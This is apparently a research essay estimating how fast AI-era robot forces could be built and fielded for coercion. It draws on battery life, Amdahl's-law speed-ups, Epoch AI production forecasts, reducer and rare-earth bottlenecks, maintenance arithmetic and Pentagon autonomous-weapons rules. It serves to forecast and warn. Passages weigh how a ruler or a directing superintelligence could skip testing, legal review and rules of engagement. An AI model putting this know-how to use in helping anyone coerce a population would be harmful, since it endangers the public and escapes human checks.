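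A robot guarding a gate could work day and night with two batteries and a charger nearby. Swappable packs last 800 to 1,200 charges, according to GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands*. If the robot runs for four hours on each charge, the pair would need replacing after about nine to thirteen months, which is a manageable expense. Batteries are a more serious limit for a robot that has to search a district or chase people with no charger nearby.

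### Whether today's bodies are good enough

Binder writes that "hardware is not the bottleneck" for robotic automation. Besides remote manipulators, he cites industrial arms, which have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century but lacked vision and intelligence. He adds that a robot doesn't need to hold human tools, because engineers can mount them directly on its arm. This works well for a drill, but a police robot with a restraining device in place of a hand would still have to catch a moving person without crushing them.

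Sceptics reply that if hardware were good enough, remotely operated robots would already be common in ordinary jobs. Human operators have general intelligence, and many people would do the work for a few dollars an hour. Binder says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, but this does not explain why it was not worthwhile elsewhere.

Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour, a remote operator costs $5 an hour, a robot costs $30,000, and all of them work 2,000 hours a year. These prices are invented but realistic. The table shows how long a robot would take to pay for itself if it worked more slowly than the person it replaced.

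| Robot's speed compared with a person | Robots and operators per worker | Yearly saving | Time to repay the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | $50,000 | 7 months |
| One third | 3 | $30,000 | 3 years |
| One fifth | 5 | $10,000 | 15 years |

If remotely operated robots were as fast and reliable as people, firms would have a strong reason to buy them. Their rarity suggests that they are several times slower or often break down. The cause may not be the robot's body, since signal delays and poor camera views, like those Rivero had in the ravine, also slow an operator. Onboard AI would avoid the delay and could watch every camera at once. Cheap humanoids are also new, so the lack of remote robot work in earlier decades is weak evidence about the machines now on sale.

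Researchers could test a robot's hand separately from the rest of the robot by strapping it to a skilled worker's forearm. The worker would do a normal day's tasks with it, then repeat them by steering a complete robot from another room. If he were nearly as fast as usual with the strapped-on hand but slow when steering the robot, the hand would be good enough, and better control might close much of the gap. If he were slow both times, AGI would need a better hand. Police officers could take the same test by trying to handcuff volunteers who resist. Because a short trial cannot reveal wear, a fleet of robots would also have to work for several thousand hours while someone counted the repairs.

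Binder's example of amputees with split hooks is a rough version of this test. It makes his claim plausible for factory work, although most of these amputees also have one natural hand. There is no comparable evidence for arrests.

### Where AI saves time in the research cycle

If today's robot hands or gears are not good enough, engineers will have to improve them through repeated cycles of design, simulation, prototyping, testing and revision. The table divides a hypothetical 20-week cycle among these steps and assumes that AI does the thinking 100 times faster.

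| Step | Weeks now | What AI can shorten | Weeks with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 5 | Almost all of it | 0.05 |
| Simulate | 3 | Almost all of it, if computing is plentiful | 0.03 |
| Make | 4 | Planning, but not cutting metal or waiting for parts | 4 |
| Test | 6 | Choosing tests and reading results, but not running them | 6 |
| Revise | 2 | Almost all of it | 0.02 |
| Total | 20 | | 10.1 |

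Testing takes 30% of this cycle. If AI made everything else 100 times faster, including the making of prototypes, Amdahl's law would give

speed-up = 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/100) ≈ 3.3

Infinitely fast AI would barely improve on this, because 1/0.3 is also about 3.3. In the table, where prototypes take as long as before, the cycle only doubles in speed.

These shares are invented. Some evidence on real ones comes from Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which combines data on 207,000 research sessions with a model of how AI could speed up each field. Hands-on work takes 38% to 41% of researchers' hours in chemistry, materials science, biomedicine and agriculture, against about 4% in most other fields, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. If AI did everything except the hands-on work, output would rise three- to fourfold in chemistry and materials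 science, and 15- to 16-fold in computer science.

With 40% of the work still manual, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 2.5 times. Anthropic's figure is higher, presumably because its model lets analysis replace some experiments. That is reasonable when a simulation can rule out a bad alloy, but less so when nobody knows how a gear will fail. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that the study also does not fully count the cost of equipment and materials.

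Scientists already notice that testing is falling behind. In a survey of 637 British and American researchers, *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, but that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and checking. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Hall notes that the survey used online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

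Physical work is not yet the main limit for most researchers. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), nearly a quarter of researchers named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Many engineers therefore face other delays that AI might reduce. As it does, more of them should find that physical testing limits their progress.

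### How to make testing faster

The 30% is not fixed. If better methods make the tests *m* times faster while AI makes the rest of the work 100 times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / (*f*/*m* + (1 − *f*)/100)

where *f* is the share of the original cycle that goes to testing.

| Testing share of the cycle | Tests as slow as now | Tests 3 times faster | Tests 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 24 | 53 |
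| 30% | 3.3 | 9 | 27 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6 | 18 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 4 | 14 |

Once AI does the thinking, making tests three times faster nearly triples the overall pace of research. Very capable AI would therefore probably put much of its effort into developing faster test methods.

Running tests in parallel is the simplest of these methods. Testing twenty designs on twenty rigs takes no longer than testing one. But parallel tests cannot make a slow failure appear sooner. If a hundred gears run for 1,000 hours each, engineers get 100,000 hours of data but still can't observe wear that starts after 5,000 hours. Engineers also need to learn from each failure before they design the next version, so some rounds of testing have to happen one after another.

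Accelerated ageing deals with slow failures by making conditions harsher. The life of a ball bearing falls with roughly the cube of the load, so at double load

test time = 10,000 hours ÷ 2³ = 1,250 hours

That shortens a test from nearly 14 months to about seven weeks. But too much load can break a part in a way that normal use never would, so engineers need some slow tests to confirm that the fast ones predict the right failure, particularly for a new material.

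AI can also shorten battery tests by predicting their results from early data. In 2020, researchers from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute wanted to find which of 224 ways of charging a battery quickly would wear it out least. Their software predicted each battery's life from its first 100 charges and used the predictions to choose what to test next. The search took 16 days instead of more than 500. A University of Michigan team reported in 2025 that its method could predict the life of new battery designs with an average error of about 7%, saving 98% of the usual testing time. But such methods learn from batteries that have already failed, and a new chemistry might fail differently.

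Using AI to choose what to test has also produced good results. A team at the University of Chicago used AI to search a million possible battery electrolytes, the liquids that carry charge between a battery's electrodes. The team started from only 58 measurements, built and tested about ten candidates in each of seven rounds, and found four that rivalled the best existing electrolytes. In protein research, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that 22% to 35% of Claude's designs stuck to their target, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test three to five designs per success instead of seven to ten. But each round of laboratory checks still takes weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, so testing fewer designs mostly saves money rather than time,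 unless the laboratory can test only a few at once.

### Robotic laboratories and new materials

Robots could shorten the time it takes to make and test materials. The best-known attempt is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. In 2023 its creators reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the software had misread many X-ray patterns, and that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. The Berkeley team accepted that people could analyse the patterns better, but maintained that the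 robots had made most of the target compounds.

The dispute matters less for motors and batteries than for new crystals, because a test bench measures a motor's torque directly, while identifying a compound from its X-ray pattern takes expert judgement. But the robots' speed was of little use while the analysis was unreliable, and an automated laboratory that produced inaccurate wear estimates would mislead engineers just as quickly.

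Evidence that AI speeds up materials research outside the laboratory is weaker than it once seemed. Toner-Rodgers (2024) reported that AI helped 1,018 scientists at a large American firm discover 44% more materials. That figure should be disregarded because MIT, where he had done the work, announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence" in the data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

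Recent results on magnets and artificial muscles show how much work can remain after a discovery. In 2025, researchers at the University of New Hampshire used AI to extract data on 67,573 magnetic compounds from scientific papers, and identified 25 that were not previously known to stay magnetic at high temperatures. The list is useful because heat weakens the magnets in motors, but a motor magnet must also resist demagnetisation and be cheap to make. The same year, a team at UNIST in South Korea made an artificial muscle weighing 1.25 grams that could support 5 kg when stiff. To move a robot's arm, the muscle would also need to contract quickly, millions of times, without a bulky heating or cooling system.

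Companies can speed up physical work if they rebuild the whole process. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules designs drugs. Most of the others make the compound, check its quality and test it in cells and mice. An actuator company could likewise put machine tools, motor winders and test rigs in one building and let AI run them overnight. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. A large state could afford them but would have to build them first.

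Figure's battery illustrates what ordinary engineering can achieve without a new material. Over three generations the company increased energy density by 94%, and the latest version costs 78% less than the one before. Keeping flames inside the pack when a cell fails took a year of modelling, physical testing and revision, and the safety standard involves 23 main tests. A ruler in a hurry could skip certification, but the thousands of untested batteries stored in his barracks could catch fire.

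In the illustration at the start, hardware design takes three of the lag's eight years. Suppose AI also finishes the control software within months. If hardware research goes only twice as fast, because prototypes and tests take as long as before, the lag falls to six and a half years. It falls to about 5.9 years if the research goes 3.3 times as fast, and to 5.3 years with the ninefold speed-up that faster tests would allow. Even instant hardware research would leave a lag of five years, because factories would still need four years to build the robots and the force would need one more to deal with resistance.

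## How fast factories can turn out robots

The four years for production in that illustration are invented. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of the real figure in April 2026. They estimate how fast output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, so that makers could sell as many as they could build.

### What the world makes now

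| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoids have the fastest growth but the least reliable trend, because their numbers are tiny and most buyers want them for research or publicity rather than work. Epoch AI has more confidence in the trend for four-legged robots, which customers buy for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90% and now sell basic four-legged models for about $1,600. If all these trends continued to 2031, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million four-legged robots and 312 million drones.

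So far humanoid production has nearly kept to its trend. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted just over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which would mean output has doubled about every seven months since 2025. Epoch AI projects a rate of 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. To reach that from the third-quarter pace, output would have to double every ten months.

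Other counts differ widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide for the first half of the year, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report with a figure more than twice as high for China alone. The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid. Even the highest figure is less than a twentieth of the 900,000 robots in the earlier example of a robot police force.

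Few of these machines do a worker's job. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, compared with 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Li (2026) writes in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making them at scale. Production is therefore ahead of the software needed to make the robots useful, and if there were a breakthrough in control, a small industry would already exist to build them.

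### How war has sped up production

A demand shock is a sudden, large and lasting rise in demand, such as during a war, that pulls capital into production. Epoch AI compared the yearly growth factor of output before and after six demand shocks. The last column shows the growth factor after the shock divided by the growth factor before it.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
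|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

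From the most comparable cases Epoch AI takes an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. For four-legged robots, which now double every ten months, the calculation runs:

growth per year now = 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3

growth per year after a shock = 2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.2, up to 2.3 × 2.2 ≈ 5.1

doubling time after a shock = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3.2 ≈ 7 months, down to 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 5.1 ≈ 5 months

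Epoch AI rounds this to between five and eight months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots it gives 10 to 16 months.

The method probably overstates slightly how much robot production could accelerate. Output of most of the wartime products was growing slowly or not at all before the shock, and it is easier to speed up a slow-growing industry than one that already more than doubles its output each year. Only American tank production started from a comparable growth rate, and its acceleration was 1.7. On the other hand, a robot that could replace a worker would be worth far more than any of these products, so it would attract more investment. None of the six products came near the tenfold yearly growth that Kokotajlo assumed for wartime mobilisation. Rubber came closest, but even with the government paying, the United States took four years to build that industry from almost nothing.

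### Building the factories

A new robot factory in China would take six to nine months to build with unlimited funding, though 10 to 12 is more usual. Epoch AI bases this estimate on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. A comparable project takes two years or more in most Western countries. Western firms could save time by refitting car plants, as Todd proposes. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

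Epoch AI bases its estimate of the factory space robots need on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility makes humanoids. Agility's target is 10,000 robots a year. Epoch AI assumes the plant could actually make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

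A ruler who wanted 900,000 robots in one year would need about two such plants, with roughly 4,000 builders and 4,000 to 11,000 operators, a workforce small enough to pay well and watch closely. But the estimate depends on a target that Agility has not come near. RoboFab now makes between 150 and 500 robots a year, and even at the higher rate, making 900,000 would take more than 20 Texas-sized plants. The comparison with cars makes the higher density believable for a mature product, but no humanoid robot is mature yet.

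### Why reducers run short first

The factories also need parts. If every part of a given kind went into robots, then

most robots per year = yearly supply of the part ÷ number of that part in each robot

and the part with the lowest result sets the limit for the whole robot. A humanoid of the fairly simple kind that Epoch AI assumes needs six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million of the first and 2 million of the second each year:

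3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The table shows the limits for other parts.

| Part | Most humanoids per year | Most four-legged robots per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's angle | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
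| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | – |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

Reducers run short first because a humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them and few other products use such precise ones. Factories make 7 billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The real limits are lower than the table suggests, since existing customers will keep buying reducers too. But Epoch AI thinks its supply figures for the sensors and screws are probably too low, because few makers publish their output.

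Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres and their makers need no clean rooms. Chinese firms are already taking business from the established Japanese ones by accepting lower margins and working closely with customers. Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and thinks it could grow 10- to 30-fold in a demand shock. That larger increase would allow 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, but only if the supply of encoders and torque sensors also grew at least fourfold.

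More complex hands could lower the limit further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed, the number of reducers per robot could triple, which would cut today's limit to about 170,000 humanoids a year. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers than other joints, and today's suppliers may lack the capacity to make them. Epoch AI isn't very worried about this, because warehouses and light factories can manage with simple grippers. Police robots would need better hands, though a ruler might fit them to only some of the robots and use simpler machines for patrols.

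### Magnets and export licences

Most robot motors contain permanent magnets made with rare-earth metals. China mines 60% of the world's rare earths and refines 91%, according to Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms*. The International Energy Agency expects demand for the magnet metals to grow by a third by 2030, and expects robots to add to that demand afterward. CRU Group's *Robots can widen the projected rare earth supply deficit* (2026) warns that humanoid robots could worsen an expected rare-earth shortage.

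The world probably makes enough magnets for anyone to build a robot police force. If each robot contained 4 kg of magnets, a million robots would need 4,000 tonnes, about 2% of the more than 200,000 tonnes made each year. Making ten million robots a year would take around a fifth of annual production, which would drive up prices and force carmakers to compete for supplies.

Access is a more serious problem. The IEA reports that some foreign carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production when China restricted exports of seven heavy rare earths in April 2025. *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) reports that China extended its controls that October to products with even trace Chinese content. New supply chains elsewhere cost more and take longer to build, which the IEA attributes partly to the lack of a large industrial base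 outside China.

From 29 December 2026 China will also require licences to export some legged robots. According to Stan's *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (2026), a robot needs a licence if it meets any one of several thresholds, including a weight of 80 kg with the battery, a top speed of 20 km/h and a range of 15 km. The hardware rule leaves out nearly all two-legged robots, so it mainly affects heavy robot dogs and the powerful joints made for them. The software rules, however, cover every legged robot and extend to simulation tools, systems for training AI models and know-how for dexterous hands. China's commerce ministry gives reconnaissance and bomb disposal as examples of military use, and says it will approve applications that meet its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026).

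A ruler's access to robots may therefore depend on his relations with Beijing. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in Fortune (2026). China's government could direct the industry's output to its police. Most other governments would have to import robots or spend years building a supply chain, however capable their AI was.

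### How many robots by the end of 2030

Epoch AI considers a case where the demand shock comes at the end of 2027. It projects that factories will by then be making 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 four-legged robots a year. Three years of wartime growth would raise humanoid output to between 10 and 30 million a year. Epoch AI lowers this estimate to account for factories and reducers, because firms would spend much of 2028 building capacity and would have only about two years of fast production. Its final ranges are yearly rates at the end of 2030.

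| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | At or near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The lowest range for humanoids requires slightly more than ordinary growth in the supply of reducers. Making 1 to 2 million robots a year would take two to four times today's supply, and making 3 million would take six times. Growth on that scale would be modest for a three-year boom. Drone production can grow sooner because it needs no special factories. Ukrainian makers started in small workshops, and world output of first-person-view drones now exceeds 2 million a year. A ruler who needed machines only to watch and kill people could therefore use drones, with almost no wait for production.

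Without a shock, forecasters expect far fewer humanoids. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts just over 510,000 a year worldwide by 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 a year from China alone, in a forecast quoted by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Such forecasts have lately been too low. Morgan Stanley raised its figure for China in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). IDC's growth rate of nearly 95% a year implies about 35,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, fewer than Counterpoint Research had counted by the end of September.

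For coercion, the total number of robots built so far matters more than the yearly rate. Suppose output stays at 200,000 a year through 2028 while firms build factories, then grows steadily to one of Epoch AI's figures by the end of 2030 and keeps growing at the same pace. The table shows how many years after the shock a government would have its 900,000 robots.

| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | Government takes every robot | Government takes one in four |
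|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 million | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 million | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |

On these figures, production would account for two to four years of the lag, even with no help from AI. A sevenfold difference in output by 2030 changes the wait by only about five months for a government that can take every robot. The share of output the government gets matters more, and so does the first year, when there are few factories.

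### Why *AI 2027* is so much faster

The build-up in *AI 2027* also starts at the end of 2027, but production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, by the end of 2028. Epoch AI considers 5 to 10 million a year plausible two years later. Output would have to grow sixtyfold in one year to get from 200,000 to 12 million, but the fastest case in Epoch AI's wartime data grew less than fivefold.

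The two forecasts differ partly because the million units a month in *AI 2027* include specialised factory equipment, much of which needs fewer precise joints than a humanoid. If all the units were humanoids of Epoch AI's design, they would need 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times today's output.

Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about who runs the build-up. Epoch AI assumes ordinary human engineers, managers and workers throughout. It does not model a superintelligence directing them, and it mostly leaves out robots that help build more robots, which it expects to matter only after the first few waves of production. *AI 2027* relies on both, and on governments waiving their rules. Growth models with a doubling time of about a year cannot resolve this disagreement, because they describe robots multiplying from their own output, while this build-up would draw on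 the whole economy.

Building times do not quite rule out the faster forecast. If refitting a car plant takes 8 to 10 months, a plant that started in January could be making robots by autumn. But robot factories and their suppliers would all have to start in the same month, with designs that worked the first time. Human firms build in waves partly because they learn from the first factory before committing to more. A superintelligence might learn enough from simulation to skip that step. The scenario's wartime precedent offers less support, since American factories took three years to go from nothing to one bomber an hour (TBPN Digest, 2025).

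A speed-up of two or three times over Epoch AI's pace seems reasonable for very capable AI backed by a government, since much of the delay comes from planning, training workers and getting new production lines running. The full sixtyfold growth requires AI to remove nearly all of these delays at once, in thousands of firms, on its first try.

### Why earlier AGI finds a smaller industry

An earlier AGI would start with fewer factories and suppliers, and Epoch AI's trends give a rough idea of how much this would set it back. The next table starts from Epoch AI's projection of 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 and assumes that output keeps doubling every nine months until AGI arrives. It then assumes that AGI causes a demand shock at the low end of Epoch AI's range, which shortens the doubling time to 6.6 months. At a rate of a million humanoids a year, factories could equip the example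 police force within a year.

| AGI arrives at the end of | Output at that point | Wait for a million a year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 200,000 a year | 15 months | April 2029 |
| 2028 | 500,000 a year | 7 months | July 2029 |
| 2029 | 1.3 million a year | None | September 2029 |

If AGI comes two years earlier, the date moves forward by less than six months, and the wait after AGI grows from nothing to 15 months. The table leaves out the time needed to build new factories, and including it would further reduce the effect of early AGI. Its figures also depend on reducer supply keeping up.

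There is a simple rule behind these numbers. If AGI comes one year earlier and production has not yet reached the target, then

date moves forward by 1 − (doubling time after AGI ÷ doubling time before AGI) years

and the rest of the year is added to the lag. With doubling times of 6.6 and 9 months, the date moves forward by about three months and the lag grows by nine. At the high end of Epoch AI's range, the doubling time after AGI is 4.9 months and the date moves forward by five and a half. If a superintelligence could make output double every month, the date would move forward by almost eleven. So the date of AGI matters most to those who expect AI to transform production, and much less to those who expect AGI to act like a wartime government.

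The rule assumes that the robot industry would keep growing without AGI. Investors are now paying for factories partly because they expect much better AI. If AI stalled, many of them would stop, and the industry would be no larger by the time a later AGI arrived. In that case, each year that AGI came earlier would bring robot production forward by almost a year.

### Signs that the limits are lifting

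Reducer output is the most useful figure to watch. Six million planetary reducers a year by 2028 would match Epoch AI's baseline, while 30 million would mean suppliers had begun to respond as they would in a demand shock. Prices and delivery times would show the change earlier. If robot makers doubled their orders and reducers still got cheaper and arrived on time, new suppliers would be keeping up with demand. Encoders and torque sensors are also worth tracking, since they are the next bottleneck after reducers.

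A humanoid factory reaching its planned output would also be good evidence. If RoboFab made several thousand robots a year, that would support the estimate of factory space, which is now based on a production target. Outside China, the equivalent evidence would be a manufacturer that could buy magnets, reducers and motors in bulk without a Chinese licence.

The two factors that Epoch AI leaves out would show up inside the factories. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports that Tesla and Figure plan production lines on which robots do some of the work. If such a line needed far fewer people per robot, robots would be doing a substantial share of the work of building robots. If a plant went from bare ground to full production in well under six months, and a second company did the same with a different product, that would be evidence that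 AI can direct a build-up.

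## Testing, upkeep and legal authority before robots can enforce

A newly built robot must go through fielding, the steps between delivery and the first use of force, before it is ready to guard a ministry. Fielding could become the main delay if AI and a wartime budget sped up production.

### From delivery to first use of force

| Step | What AI could shorten | Could a crisis government skip it? | Main risk of skipping it |
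|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests | Choosing tests, reading results, simulated trials | Mostly | A fault shared by every robot first appears on the street |
| Training of units | Lessons, drills, advice on the job | Partly | Robots stand idle or injure the officers beside them |
| Spare parts | Predicting wear, ordering early | For a few weeks | The force shrinks as joints and batteries fail |
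| Communications | Network planning | Only if robots act alone | Robots lose contact or obey an intruder |
| Rules of engagement | Drafting, trying them out in simulation | Yes, by allowing force against almost anyone | Robots attack the ruler's own supporters |
| Legal authority | Drafting | Yes, by decree | Officials and soldiers treat the orders as illegal |

Acceptance tests are the checks a buyer runs on delivered machines before putting them into service. It might take an hour to check that a robot walks, sees and stops on command. It takes much longer to find out how often it uses force on the wrong person, because rare errors show up only in a large number of trials. If testers see no errors in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. So

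error-free trials needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

A test site that can stage 100 realistic encounters with volunteers each day would need three days to show that fewer than one encounter in 100 goes wrong, a month to show fewer than one in 1,000, and 300 days to show fewer than one in 10,000. AI could run millions of simulated encounters first and pick the hardest ones for the volunteers, and a government could open more sites. But any software update that changes how the robots behave may invalidate the old results.

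Engineers can copy working software to every robot at once, but operators, technicians and commanders still have to learn their jobs. American plans for military drones suggest how long this takes even when leaders are in a hurry. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put scattered military drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the target for initial capability is 1 October 2027 and that one of the first tasks is to direct the services on career fields for robotics. A military that has flown drones for decades is therefore allowing a year to organise. A ruler who only wanted to hold his capital could manage with a much smaller organisation.

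Robots that send video to supervisors also need a network. If each robot sends 5 megabits a second, 200 robots around one public square send a gigabit a second, which is probably more than a typical phone mast can receive. Governments often shut down mobile networks during protests, which would cut off the robots too unless they had their own network. AI could plan that network in a day, but crews would still have to install the radios.

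Rules of engagement set when and against whom a force may use violence. Human officers can follow a vague rule such as "reasonable force" by using their judgement. For a robot to follow it, programmers have to decide what counts as reasonable, and someone with legal authority has to approve their decision. In November 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let police kill with remote-controlled robots in extreme situations, but it reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry. The police already owned the robots and lacked only the legal authority, which a ruler with emergency powers could have granted within hours.

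### Keeping 1,000 robots on the street

Robots break down, so a force needs more of them than it has on patrol. Availability is the share of time that a machine is fit for work:

availability = working time between failures ÷ (working time between failures + repair time)

Robot makers publish little about how often humanoids fail, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between failures, and each failure takes it off the street for 25 hours, including towing, waiting for parts and testing. Then

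availability = 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 80%

robots needed = 1,000 ÷ 0.8 = 1,250

Recharging hardly affects this if the robots can swap their own batteries in three minutes, as Atlas does.

Together, 1,000 working robots fail ten times an hour. If each repair takes five hours of hands-on work, 50 technicians must be working at any moment. At five people per post, as before, the force needs 250 technicians, or one for every four robots on the street. The table shows how the number of technicians changes with reliability and repair time.

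| Hours between failures | Hours off the street per failure | Availability | Robots needed | Technicians needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 44% | 2,250 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 25 | 80% | 1,250 | 250 |
| 100 | 10 | 91% | 1,100 | 250 |
| 500 | 25 | 95% | 1,050 | 50 |

Delivering parts faster reduces the number of robots a police force needs, but not the number of technicians, because each repair takes as much work as before. Better reliability reduces both, which is one reason Lee's doubts about repairs matter for a police force as well as for an economy. Even for a rich government, throwing broken robots away instead of repairing them makes sense only for very cheap machines, such as small drones. At 100 hours between failures, keeping 1,000 robots on the street would use up about 88,000 a year.

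The force also needs a steady supply of spare parts. If a third of failures call for a new joint, it needs 80 joints a day, and if deliveries take a month, it has to keep 2,400 in stock. A government that imported its robots from China could run out of joints within weeks of losing the export licence. AI could spot worn joints before they fail and order replacements early, but that would not help if the supplier had stopped selling.

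Technicians could therefore disable a robot force, though more slowly than mutinous soldiers could. If failures strike at random and all repairs stop, half of the working robots break down in about 69 hours at the 100-hour failure rate, or in two weeks at the 500-hour rate. At the 100-hour rate, the earlier example of a country with 57,000 machine-filled posts would need about 14,000 technicians. If robots did nine-tenths of the hands-on repairs, it would need about 1,400.

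### American rules on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains the main American rules. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such a weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before they approve fielding, the officials must verify that realistic tests covered an enemy's likely countermeasures, that operators have adequate training and that lawyers have completed a review.

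Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, are the largest group exempt from senior approval. The directive covers non-lethal force too, so a robot that chose for itself whom to stun would need approval. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, which might include a robot that seizes people with its bare hands. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, surroundings or targets change substantially, so robots approved for a foreign battlefield would need another before the military could use them on crowds at home.

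The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, but a government in a hurry could rewrite those. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the approvals, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how much delay the approvals cause.

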